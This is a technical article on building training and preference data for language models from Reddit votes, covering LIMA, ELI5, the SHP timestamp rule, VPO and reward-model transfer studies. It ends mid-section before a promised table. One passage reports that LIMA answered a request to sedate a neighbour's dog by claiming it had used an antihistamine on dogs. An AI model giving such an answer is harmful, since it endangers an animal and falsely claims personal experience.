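Reddit users may have been better than WebGPT at rejecting false assumptions in questions. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022), a study of how long answers are put together, found that about 10% of ELI5 answers reject an assumption in the question. WebGPT's developers reported that it usually accepted such assumptions. If somebody asks why something happens and it doesn't, the most useful reply says so. The same study found more examples and explanation in ELI5 answers than in those written by WebGPT's demonstrators or taken from Wikipedia, but also more sentences that served no clear purpose.

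### Which Reddit posts did LIMA use?

People often cite *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as proof that a small, careful selection of forum posts is enough to train a good assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a few consistent examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

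Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose the Reddit examples by hand from the most upvoted posts in r/WritingPrompts, including love poems and short science fiction. They also took the titles of 70 r/AskReddit questions, only for testing the finished model, and left out the replies because "the top answers are not necessarily reliable".

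LIMA was not trained on any Reddit answers to real questions. Zhou and colleagues selected Stack Exchange answers automatically, taking the top answer to a highly rated question if it scored at least 10. They didn't trust votes to select answers on Reddit, because "highly upvoted Reddit answers tend to be humorous or trolling" and a witty comment quite often gets more votes than an informative one. They used votes to shortlist stories, which a person then read.

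LIMA did well for its time. Across 300 test prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The competing models date from April 2023.

The researchers also tested why the selection worked, using smaller models and having GPT-3.5 grade the answers from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference. This is decent evidence that quality matters more than quantity, but it is weak evidence about the value of votes. Besides requiring a minimum score, the filters removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or mentioned other answers, and any of these could account for the improvement.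 The tests also used only Stack Exchange and wikiHow, so the contribution of the 150 Reddit stories is unknown.

Those style filters target the same kind of habit as the "Edit" in the answer about boats. They didn't remove it completely. When a test prompt asked for something to slip into a noisy neighbour's dog's food, LIMA replied that it had used an antihistamine to quiet dogs before. The model has never owned a dog, and a person on a forum may well have. (It is also an unsafe answer, which Zhou and colleagues include as an example of one.)

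### Rewriting the answers instead of copying them

More recent projects often keep the human question and have a model write the answer. For example, *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) used two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, to generate new responses to 453,889 requests that people had typed to chatbots.

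Several studies have found that model-written answers make better training targets than the originals. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), small models improved a lot on every dataset when a larger model wrote their training answers and the amount of data stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the larger model's answers had better formatting and showed their reasoning. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) reports that training on synthetic answers to product questions could produce more accurate models than training on crowdsourced answers, possibly because the crowdsourced ones were less consistent.

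According to *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), the original answers typically work better on the task they come from, while answers written by GPT-4 models carry over better to other tasks. Mistral, a small open model, trained on 1,000 commonsense questions, got 72% of such questions right with the original answers and 71% with GPT-4o's. On school mathematics problems, which it hadn't trained on, it got 38% right with the original answers and 48% with GPT-4o's. The original answers' advantage on their own task wasn't reliable, since with Mistral they did better on only two of the four tasks.

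This is indirect evidence about Reddit, because benchmark labels and crowdsourced answers to product questions are often terse, unlike a popular 130-word explanation of why Oreos go soft. It would be fairly easy to fine-tune one model on top-voted ELI5 answers and another on model-written answers to the same questions, then have people compare the results. Given WebGPT's results in 2021, the model-written answers would probably win on accuracy and thoroughness today.

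One explanation for these results is that a model learns most easily from text similar to what it would generate. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applies this idea by collecting several existing responses to each request and training on those the base model rates most probable. Human writing does badly by this standard. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human and synthetic fine-tuning data and found that, before fine-tuning, the models predicted the human responses less well than the synthetic ones. The human responses were also about a third as long and had a more varied vocabulary.

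That variety may be worth keeping. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) found that fine-tuned models strongly inherit the formatting habits of the model that wrote their training responses, such as how often it uses headings and lists. They also showed signs of inheriting its appeal to LLM judges, so some of the benchmark advantage of synthetic answers may come from a style that LLM judges rate highly. Models trained to imitate Reddit pick up different habits, such as mentioning edits and pets that don't exist.

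Developers still use Reddit in training data, but increasingly as raw material for synthetic examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists a source of synthetic questions and answers named "Reddit To Flashcards". It makes up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) similarly turns web documents in general into question-and-answer pairs, by matching them to about 18 million templates drawn from real users' requests. In a controlled comparison, a model pretrained on these pairs gave better free-form responses than one pretrained on ordinary text.

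*LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, starts from comments that Reddit users wrote to people in distress. For one of its models, the researchers took posts with more than ten comments, picked up to three comments at random from each, regardless of score, and had GPT-5-nano rewrite them to be more supportive while still sounding like Reddit. They then trained the model to turn each original comment into its revision, so the human comments served as text to improve on.

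### Can you still get ELI5?

The main copy of ELI5 on Hugging Face no longer works. It relied on an outside archive of Reddit posts, and its page now calls the dataset "defunct" because the source data is unavailable. In April 2023 Reddit announced new restrictions on outside access to its data, and on May 1 it banned Pushshift, the archive that many researchers used, according to a timeline by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites. *Investigating Wit, Creativity, and Detectability of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Pushshift later had to limit access to Reddit moderators only.

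Other copies of ELI5 survive. Meta's *kilt_tasks* has a folder with the KILT version, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5* describes another with 325,475 pairs of questions and answers. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used the second copy to test programs that detect AI-generated text. The test required writing that was certainly human, and the original ELI5 ends in 2019, before chatbots could have written much of it. A model then answered 15,000 of the same questions to provide the other half of the test.

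The copy they used is enough to train a model to imitate the answers, although the licence for the underlying Reddit data is unclear. It contains only questions and answers, so a developer can't raise the score threshold or check whether an answer was popular or just the only one. The original release listed a score for every answer but not when each answer was posted, which makes the scores hard to compare.

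## How are votes turned into preference pairs?

To build a vote pair, a developer takes two comments on the same post and decides which one Reddit's readers preferred. Picking the comment with the higher score is the obvious method, but it can favor early comments, which have longer to collect votes. A higher score may only mean that more people saw the comment, a problem known as exposure bias.

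Scores run higher in busy subreddits and popular threads, so a score of 40 may be ordinary in one thread and exceptional in another. Pairing two comments from the same post removes that difference, but not the advantage a comment gets from being posted earlier.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, measured this kind of head start for posts. They compared pairs of posts that shared the same YouTube video in the same subreddit, leaving out ties. If timing made no difference, the later post should win about half the time. As the researchers allowed longer gaps between the two posts, the later post's share of wins settled at 44%, from about four hours on. They attribute this to the earlier post's longer exposure, but some users may also have ignored the later post because it was a repeat. The figure doesn't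 apply directly to comments, which compete with one another on a single page.

### The timestamp rule

To account for the head start, SHP includes only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. Suppose that a comment's score is roughly its number of readers multiplied by the rate at which they upvote it. If the later comment has a higher score but had no more readers than the earlier one, its upvote rate must be higher. SHP excludes pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score, because readers may have liked that comment better or more people may have read it.

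Take a thread with four comments, posted 0, 10, 60 and 120 minutes after the first, with scores of 40, 90, 12 and 30. Four comments make six pairs:

| Pair | Earlier comment's score | Later comment's score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 40 | 90 | Yes, score ratio 2.25 |
| 1st and 3rd | 40 | 12 | No |
| 1st and 4th | 40 | 30 | No |
| 2nd and 3rd | 90 | 12 | No |
| 2nd and 4th | 90 | 30 | No |
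| 3rd and 4th | 12 | 30 | Yes, score ratio 2.5 |

The rule keeps only two pairs. Readers probably did prefer the second comment, with 90 points, to the third, with 12. But the rule excludes this pair because the second comment was posted 50 minutes earlier, and it doesn't estimate how much of the difference that explains. For every pair, SHP also records the score ratio, which is the higher score divided by the lower one.

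Stanford's documentation contains a mistake that could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset. The introduction correctly states that the preferred comment was written later and still scored higher. The list of selection criteria reverses the order, requiring that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. The *seconds_difference* field confirms that the introduction is right, because it records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and the documentation specifies that it is never negative. Following the reversed criterion in the example would select exactly the four pairs that SHP excludes and omit the two that it keeps. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which trains and tests on SHP, gives the rule in the correct direction.

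### What the other filters do

SHP's builders chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, where they expected posts to ask a question or give an instruction and users to value helpfulness in replies. They also wanted answers to have some objective basis rather than rest entirely on personal experience, so they included r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans. These criteria exclude communities that vote mainly for jokes, although a funny answer can still win in a serious subreddit. They applied the criteria fairly loosely, since SHP includes 41,646 pairs from r/changemyview, where people argue about opinions, and 32,945 from r/asksciencefiction, where people discuss how fictional worlds work.

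Five of the subreddits (r/askengineers, r/askculinary, r/askbaking, r/changemyview and r/askacademia) supply 62% of the pairs. A quarter of the dataset is about cooking or baking, while r/askhistorians, which has strict moderators, supplies less than 1%.

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit. The builders therefore started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search function to look for the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept only posts with a score of at least 10. The sample therefore consists of popular questions and questions similar to them. Popular threads have more votes to learn from, but routine questions that get few replies are underrepresented.

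Each comment in SHP needed a score of at least 2, meaning at least one net upvote from someone other than its author. This removes comments that nobody noticed or that readers voted down. The lower-scoring comment in a pair is therefore usually still an acceptable answer, and a reward model gets few examples of answers that readers rejected outright. The minimum also keeps the score ratio meaningful by preventing division by zero or a negative score.

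SHP includes only unedited text posts from before 2023 that were not flagged as adult content. A text post gives the model the same question that the commenters read, which a link to another page would not. Excluding edited posts ensures that the dataset contains the version of the question people answered, but it also loses posts where the asker later added a useful detail. The rule applies only to posts, so commenters may still have edited their comments after people voted. The date limit also means that SHP contains very little text written by chatbots, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

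The builders excluded comments by deleted accounts, by moderators and by the person who wrote the post. Moderators often post announcements and askers often thank people, so their comments tend not to be answers. The builders also removed the URLs from hyperlinks and kept only the linked words, so an answer that earned its votes by pointing to a good source can seem to have little content.

Finally, Stanford collected at most 50 comments per post. Without a cap, a few very large threads would dominate the data, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of comments. Fifty comments can still make 1,225 pairs, although the timestamp rule and the other filters leave far fewer. The same comment can appear in many of those pairs, so Stanford suggests that developers also limit how many pairs they use from each post.

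### From 385,563 pairs to 4.8 million

SHP has 385,563 pairs, which are split by post into training, validation and test sets so that a model is never tested on a thread it was trained on.

Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs, more than 12 times as many, according to its dataset card. The pairs come from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, and the repository has separate folders for the two sources. The builders kept the same criteria for selecting subreddits, but the new subreddits include r/moviesuggestions and r/suggestmeabook, where a good answer depends a lot on taste.

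The builders set lower thresholds for Stack Exchange because its moderation is stricter. A post needs a score of only 5, and an answer can have a negative score, on the theory that users there vote answers down for being wrong and not for being rude. This restores some of the bad answers that SHP lacks. The timestamp rule still applies. In a sample record about whether to admit to having reviewed somebody's paper, the preferred answer has a score of 5 and appeared more than six hours after the other, which has a score of 2. (The selection criteria on the new card repeat the reversed wording.)

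### What the timestamp rule leaves uncorrected

The argument for the rule depends on the later comment having no more readers than the earlier one. This may not hold, because votes also affect the order of comments on the page, and a later comment that moves ahead can have far more readers from then on.

Suppose two comments are equally good, and 5% of the people who read either one upvote it. The first goes up while the thread is quiet, and by the time the second appears it has one upvote from 40 readers. The second comment's first two readers both happen to upvote it, and it moves to the top. A thousand more people then open the thread. All of them read the top comment and 400 of them scroll down to the other. The later comment gains another 50 votes and the earlier one gains 20, for final scores of 53 and 22 with the authors' automatic votes. SHP's rule would accept this pair, with a score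 ratio of 2.4, even though readers liked the two comments equally. (Herding, the influence of visible scores on later voters, could widen the gap further.)

The number of minutes between two comments in a thread is also a poor measure of the earlier one's head start, because traffic varies. Hu and colleagues found that the average scores of posts rise and fall with the hour and the day of the week. A comment posted at 4 a.m. might get hardly any readers in the four hours before the next one, while a ten-minute lead at a busy hour could bring hundreds of readers. SHP treats these cases the same. If the earlier comment wins the night-time pair, SHP discards the pair, although the lead gave that comment almost no advantage and the scores were probably a fair comparison. If the later comment wins, it has overcome only a small disadvantage, so the result is weaker evidence than the four-hour gap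 suggests.

The rule also restricts which comments can be winners. Apart from comments with identical timestamps, the first comment in a thread can appear in SHP only as the loser of a pair, and the last only as the winner. In the example, the first comment has 40 points, more than two of the other three, but its only pair is the one it lost. If the first comment has the highest score in the thread, it appears in no pairs, so even an excellent answer is left out of the training data.

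A reward model isn't given the timestamps, but it may infer them from the text, for example if late comments tend to be longer or to mention earlier replies. It could then learn to reward those features whether or not they make a comment more helpful. A researcher could check this fairly easily by taking pairs of comments with almost equal scores and testing how well a model can predict from the text alone which one came later. If it does much better than chance, some of what models learn from SHP may be about timing.

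Hu and colleagues corrected for timing differently, by keeping only pairs of posts made within 30 minutes of each other. This reduces the earlier post's head start without requiring the later post to win, but it leaves far fewer pairs. LitBench, a dataset of story pairs, combines a timestamp rule with further filters.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, balanced their data on many circumstances at once. They labelled link posts as high-scoring or low-scoring for their subreddit and day, then predicted the label without the text, using the hour, the weekday, the age of the post, the linked website, the subreddit and how often the author posted. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.844. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random high-scoring post above a random low-scoring one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The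 researchers then grouped posts with similar predictions and kept equal numbers of high and low scorers in each group. This cut the AUC to 0.508 and left 49,112 posts.

An AUC of 0.844 is high for a prediction that uses no information about a post's quality, although timing is only part of the information it does use. Comments may be less predictable this way, since two comments in the same thread already share a subreddit and a post. Balancing is more flexible than SHP's rule because an early comment can still win. But it only corrects for recorded circumstances, and Reddit doesn't publish how many people saw each comment.

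Some large datasets use a simpler rule based only on votes. Wang and colleagues picked two replies to a post at random and preferred the one with more net votes. *PrefPalette* (2025) has about 6.8 million pairs, 10,000 from each of 680 subreddits, and labels the comment with more upvotes as preferred. Using only votes yields more pairs per thread (all six in the example), but when the earlier comment is preferred, its lead could be partly due to longer exposure.

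### How strong is the preference?

Standard preference labels don't record how much better the preferred comment scored, but SHP includes both comments' scores, so developers can use them to filter or weight the pairs.

The simplest way is to discard pairs with close scores. Stanford suggests training only on pairs above a chosen score ratio, such as 2, because those pairs provide a stronger signal. When the SHP team did this for r/askculinary, with no more than five pairs per post, their model became more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest.

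Wang and colleagues got a different result with Stack Exchange. They grouped pairs by the difference between the two scores, from 1–2 points up to 11 or more, trained a model on each group and tested it on several preference benchmarks. They concluded that the size of the gap made no significant difference. On RewardBench, the model trained on the smallest gaps was less accurate (79.9%, against 84–86% for the others), but on another benchmark it did slightly better than the rest. The two findings are compatible because the SHP team tested whether a model could predict more votes from the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues tested it on other kinds of preference data. Grouping pairs by difference also gives different results from grouping them by ratio. Scores of 12 against 2 and 900 against 890 both differ by 10, but their ratios are 6 and 1.01.

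Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep the close pairs but ask the model to be less sure about them. VPO stands for vote-based preference optimization. Instead of telling the model that the winner is preferred with probability 1, it sets a target probability from the votes:

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the scores of the winner and the loser, and $c$ is a constant, which Cho and colleagues set to 1. The formula, which comes from Bayesian statistics, starts both responses off equal, with $c$ votes each, and then adds the real votes. This keeps the target closer to 50% when there are few votes.

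For the first surviving pair in the example, with scores of 90 and 40, the target is 91/132, or about 69%. The loss then becomes

$$\text{loss} = -p \log P(\text{winner preferred}) - (1 - p) \log P(\text{loser preferred})$$

and is lowest when the model predicts exactly 69%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a difference in reward of log(91/41), or about 0.8. With the standard label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training never stops pushing the two responses apart. In the paper's own example, a thread about cutting the sugar in a cheesecake, a pair with scores of 101 and 9 gets a target of 91%, and a pair with 15 and 14 gets 52%.

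With $c = 1$, the target depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two scores once there are more than a handful of votes. Scores of 5 and 2 give a target of 67%, while scores of 500 and 200, which have the same ratio, give 71%.

Cho and colleagues applied this to DPO, creating VDPO, and to IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed difference in reward, creating VIPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B on SHP and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each model's answers with those it gave before preference training. The test prompts came from SHP and from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows LLaMA's win rates with and without a correction for length. Conservative DPO is a useful control because it also softens the labels, but it gives every pair the same target, here 70%, regardless of the votes.

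| Method | SHP prompts | Length-corrected | AlpacaFarm prompts | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 48.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% | 45.2% |
| VDPO | 51.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% |
| IPO | 48.8% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 48.5% |
| VIPO | 49.6% | 47.6% | 51.7% | 49.7% |

The judge found LLaMA's answers worse after ordinary DPO on SHP, and VDPO reversed most of that decline. But conservative DPO, which ignores the vote counts, achieved 64% to 86% of VDPO's improvement over DPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from not treating the labels as certain. Using the vote counts adds another 3 or 4 points. VIPO improved on IPO in three of the four columns and did very slightly worse in the other. For Pythia, the gains in uncorrected win rate were within the margins of error.

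The length-corrected figures for LLaMA are all below 50%, so after that correction no method made the model better than it was before training on SHP's pairs. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement on SHP after correcting for length. Weighting by votes may also encourage longer answers. Cho and colleagues found that preferred comments with a large lead in votes had an average length of 529, against 462 for those with a small lead, and that their vote-based methods produced longer answers on SHP.

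There is a good theoretical reason to want the strength of a preference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out what DPO would do if it reached its objective perfectly. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the first response, training multiplies the odds of the model producing it instead of the second by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

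where $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds rise about 58-fold if 60% of people prefer the first response, and about 3.5 billion-fold if 90% do. A small error in the share therefore makes an enormous difference to the ideal result, although real training doesn't get close to it.

Chen and colleagues point out that most preference datasets don't include that share. SHP, for example, gives only the combined result. VPO's formula would estimate the share well if 130 people had each read both comments and 90 had chosen the first. But SHP's scores are net totals from readers who may have seen only one of the comments. In the earlier example of two equally good comments that finished with 53 and 22 points, VPO would set the target at 70% when it should be 50%.

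## What do reward models learn from votes, and does it transfer?

Stanford trained two preference models, called SteamSHP, on SHP. The larger one picks the higher-scoring comment in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The test pairs come from unseen threads in the same 18 subreddits as the training data. Developers usually need a reward model to generalize further than this, because it may have to judge answers written by other models to questions that didn't come from Reddit.

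### Predicting votes on new threads

Both versions of SteamSHP started as FLAN-T5, a family of fairly small language models from Google. SteamSHP-XL has 3 billion parameters, and SteamSHP-Large has 780 million. Given a post, two responses marked A and B, and the question of which is better, each model outputs a single letter. Stanford also trained them on data from Anthropic, in which people talking to a chatbot chose the more helpful of two replies. Some of the test pairs come from that data too, but they hardly affect the average, since SteamSHP-Large has an accuracy of 73.1% on them and 72.0% overall.

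Stanford NLP trained *SteamSHP-Large* on only 125,000 of the 392,000 available pairs, according to the model's documentation. The team left out examples that were too long and filtered the SHP pairs by score ratio and number of pairs per post, as it had for r/askculinary.

Preferences are much easier to predict in some subreddits than in others. Stanford reports accuracy ranging from 65% to 80% across subreddits for a single model trained on all 18. The smaller SteamSHP gets 66.6% of pairs right on r/askbaking and 68.4% on r/askphilosophy, but 78.9% on r/askphysics and 79.6% on r/legaladvice. Its highest accuracy is 82.3%, on r/asksocialscience, but with fewer than 200 test pairs there, the true value could easily be five points lower. Perhaps bad legal answers are easy to spot, while two baking suggestions may both be fine.

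Accuracy also rises with the score ratio, because strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones. A pair with scores of 12 and 11 would have the opposite label if two more people had upvoted the lower-scoring one. Stanford therefore recommends reporting accuracy as a curve across score ratios instead of a single number.

Single numbers from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report 83.2% on SHP for a reward model built on Google's PaLM 2 S. A test set with fewer close pairs could account for much of the ten-point difference between this result and SteamSHP's.

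Stanford NLP's demonstration of SteamSHP gives some idea of what the model has learned. Someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 asks what to do with them. One response suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". SteamSHP-Large picks the second. That choice is quite plausible as a guess about Reddit votes, but harder to defend as a judgment of which response is more helpful, which is how the documentation describes the model's output.

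Stanford also warns that a model will do poorly on subreddits unrelated to the ones it trained on, such as r/askcarguys for a model trained on r/askculinary, but the documentation doesn't quantify this. Readers of both subreddits should value clear, specific advice, so a model that had learned to recognize it should do reasonably well on both. The warning suggests that much of what a model trained on r/askculinary learns is about cooking, or about what cooks on Reddit approve of.

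### Weak models and noisy labels

An accuracy of 73% could mean that the model is too weak to identify the better comment, or that many of the labels don't depend on the text, in which case a much better model wouldn't help.

SHP's builders ask people who use the dataset to cite Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, who developed a way of measuring how much a given type of model can learn about a label from a text. Their motivating example is encryption. Encrypting a restaurant review doesn't remove any information about whether the reviewer liked the food, since anyone with the key can recover it. But an ordinary language model can no longer use that information. The researchers therefore measure usable information relative to a family of models, V:

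$$\text{usable information} = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $X$ is the text. A model's loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label, in bits. $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that models in the family can achieve when they predict the label without the text, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest they can achieve with it. SHP's labels are split about evenly between A and B, so $H_V(Y)$ is about 1 bit.

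The paper predates SHP and doesn't measure it, but two imaginary datasets show why accuracy alone is a limited guide. In the first, every pair is a mild preference, and the best possible model gives the likelier winner a 73% chance each time. The text provides about 0.16 bits of information per pair about which comment wins. In the second, 46% of the pairs are completely clear and the rest are coin tosses. The best model is again right 73% of the time, but the text provides an average of 0.46 bits per pair. No model can improve on either result, but a developer who could identify and remove the coin tosses from the second dataset would have nearly perfect labels.

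The measure can also be calculated for a single example. For a balanced pair, it is 1 plus log₂ of the probability the model gives the labelled winner. A probability of 73% scores 0.55 bits, while 27% scores −0.89, which is worse than guessing without the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that some were mislabelled.

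A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the raspberry thread, a model that has learned nothing about enzymes might well rate the Pectinex comment too low. Trying a stronger model can help distinguish a weak model from a noisy label. SteamSHP improved by only 0.8 points when it grew from 780 million to 3 billion parameters. Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward models on three sizes of PaLM 2 and got 80.2%, 82.0% and 83.2%. These small gains suggest that noise accounts for a good part of the remaining errors, though a current model might still learn something that these older ones missed.

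SHP's labels are certain to contain some noise because of how they are inferred. In the earlier example of two equally good comments that finished with 53 and 22 points, no model could predict the winner from the text better than chance. If 30% of pairs were like that, a model that got all the others right would have an overall accuracy of 85%. Paid labels have limits too, since two raters who compared TL;DR summaries agreed on only 72% of pairs.

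A model can also be overtrained with little loss of accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass, accuracy on new examples had fallen only slightly from its peak, while usable information was at its lowest. The models had become less certain of the right answers well before they began to choose wrong ones. This matters for a reward model because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward, not just which response wins. The risk is higher with SHP because the same comment appears in many pairs, and Stanford advises training for fewer passes.

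### Votes first, paid comparisons second

Votes might still be a good way to start training a reward model, even if a model trained only on them is a poor judge. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pretraining and the final training on a small preference dataset. In this stage, the model learns from a million or more pairs taken from public websites.

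The researchers built 1.1 million Reddit pairs from the Pushshift archive. For each post, they sampled two chains of comments that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. A pair could therefore come from deep inside a thread and include the preceding conversation, whereas SHP uses only top-level comments. They removed deleted comments and bots, and used 50 subreddits that they thought had the best data. These included r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, but also r/Showerthoughts, r/gaming and r/mildlyinteresting. They don't describe correcting for when the comments were posted.

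Another 5.8 million pairs came from Stack Exchange. The team scored each answer by the rounded logarithm of its upvotes, plus a point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 5 and 6 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. This removes many near-ties. The remaining 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia. Each contains a section of an article before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, with the restored version as the preferred one.

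The researchers then changed the form of the pairs. If comment A beat comment B, they attached a tag to each comment and trained the model to rate "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B", instead of rating A above B. The model then only has to learn that A is good and B is bad, without placing them on a common scale. This raised accuracy by about 5 points when the final training used 500 pairs, and by 2 points when it used 5,000.

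Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn them when the final dataset ranks things differently. They tested this on a toy problem, in which the model learned an arbitrary ranking of 676 two-letter symbols after first training on a scrambled version of it. The more scrambled the first ranking, the less it helped, and past some point it was worse than skipping the first training. So training first on votes that rank answers very differently from paid raters could make a reward model worse, even if there are many votes.

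The forum stage helped overall. The team tested it on the TL;DR comparisons, a task of choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and five sets of moral judgments. With 500 pairs of final training data, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the improvement was smaller. The researchers call this better sample efficiency, meaning that a model already trained on forum pairs needs fewer expensive comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

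Pairs from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia all improved sample efficiency. Wikipedia's pairs involve no votes, so some of the benefit probably comes from a general ability to tell careful writing from careless or hostile writing. Combining two models that judged summaries, one first trained on Reddit pairs and the other on Stack Exchange pairs, improved accuracy by only about half a point. If the models had learned very different things from the two forums, combining them should have helped more.

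In one experiment, a model was first trained only on which of two Reddit comments won. With very little final training data, it did better than a model that had skipped this stage, but with more data it did worse. The Reddit stage helped consistently only when the model also learned to imitate the better comment in each pair. Imitation alone made almost no difference, so the votes contributed something. The researchers guess that a model trained on votes alone learns trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that learning to predict the whole text pushes it towards more substantial ones.

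Another experiment replaced the losing Reddit comment with text from a language model. Training on these pairs transferred much better to the test of sensible continuations and somewhat better to the TL;DR comparisons, but results for moral judgments were mixed. The lower-voted comment wasn't essential for transfer, though both tests that improved contain a lot of model-written text, which may explain the gains.

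### Reddit against Quora and Stack Exchange

Askell and colleagues tested their models only after some final training. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, also tested models straight after training on votes. They collected 800,000 vote pairs each from Reddit, Stack Exchange and the question-and-answer site Quora, and trained one copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table shows how often, in percent, each copy chose the right response on five benchmarks. ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, is included for reference.

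| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

PPE-Human contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. GPT-4 made most of the judgments in RMB, and people checked them. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include answers with deliberate flaws.

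Reddit's most discouraging result is 55.1% on PPE-Human, where guessing would get 50%. Stack Exchange's lead over guessing is two and a half times as large. But Reddit isn't always the worst source, since it beats Quora by eight points on RewardBench and almost two on PPE-Objective.

Wang and colleagues also had each model predict the preferences in the other datasets. For this comparison they added HelpSteer2, a small dataset labelled by trained annotators who followed guidelines. Of the models trained on the three forums, the Stack Exchange model generalized best. Because of these two comparisons, they left Reddit and Quora out of their main training run, so its results might not hold for Reddit.

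### What 15 million Stack Exchange pairs taught

The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tested them as the number of pairs grew. All three became steadily better at spotting deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. On six tests that used questions with a checkable answer, the smallest model didn't improve on any, the middle one improved slightly on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.

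Training on more votes didn't make the models better at predicting subjective preferences. On choices from Chatbot Arena, on HelpSteer2 and on GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. They found that with more data and larger models, the models' choices generally depended less on which answer was longer or had more formatting. If a benchmark's labels favour long answers, a model that relies less on length will seem to get worse.

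They found that early in training, a model was right on 82% of the Stack Exchange pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second gradually rose. The voters did favour longer answers, but the models at first exaggerated this preference, and it took millions of pairs to correct that. Reddit vote datasets are usually far smaller, which may be one reason length bias keeps appearing in experiments with SHP.

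After the style correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of the subjective tests, but extra training data still brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the people behind these benchmarks disagree about more than style.

The vote-trained models were most clearly useful as a starting point for training on other preference data. This table compares 72-billion-parameter models with and without the earlier training on forum votes, after correcting for length and formatting.

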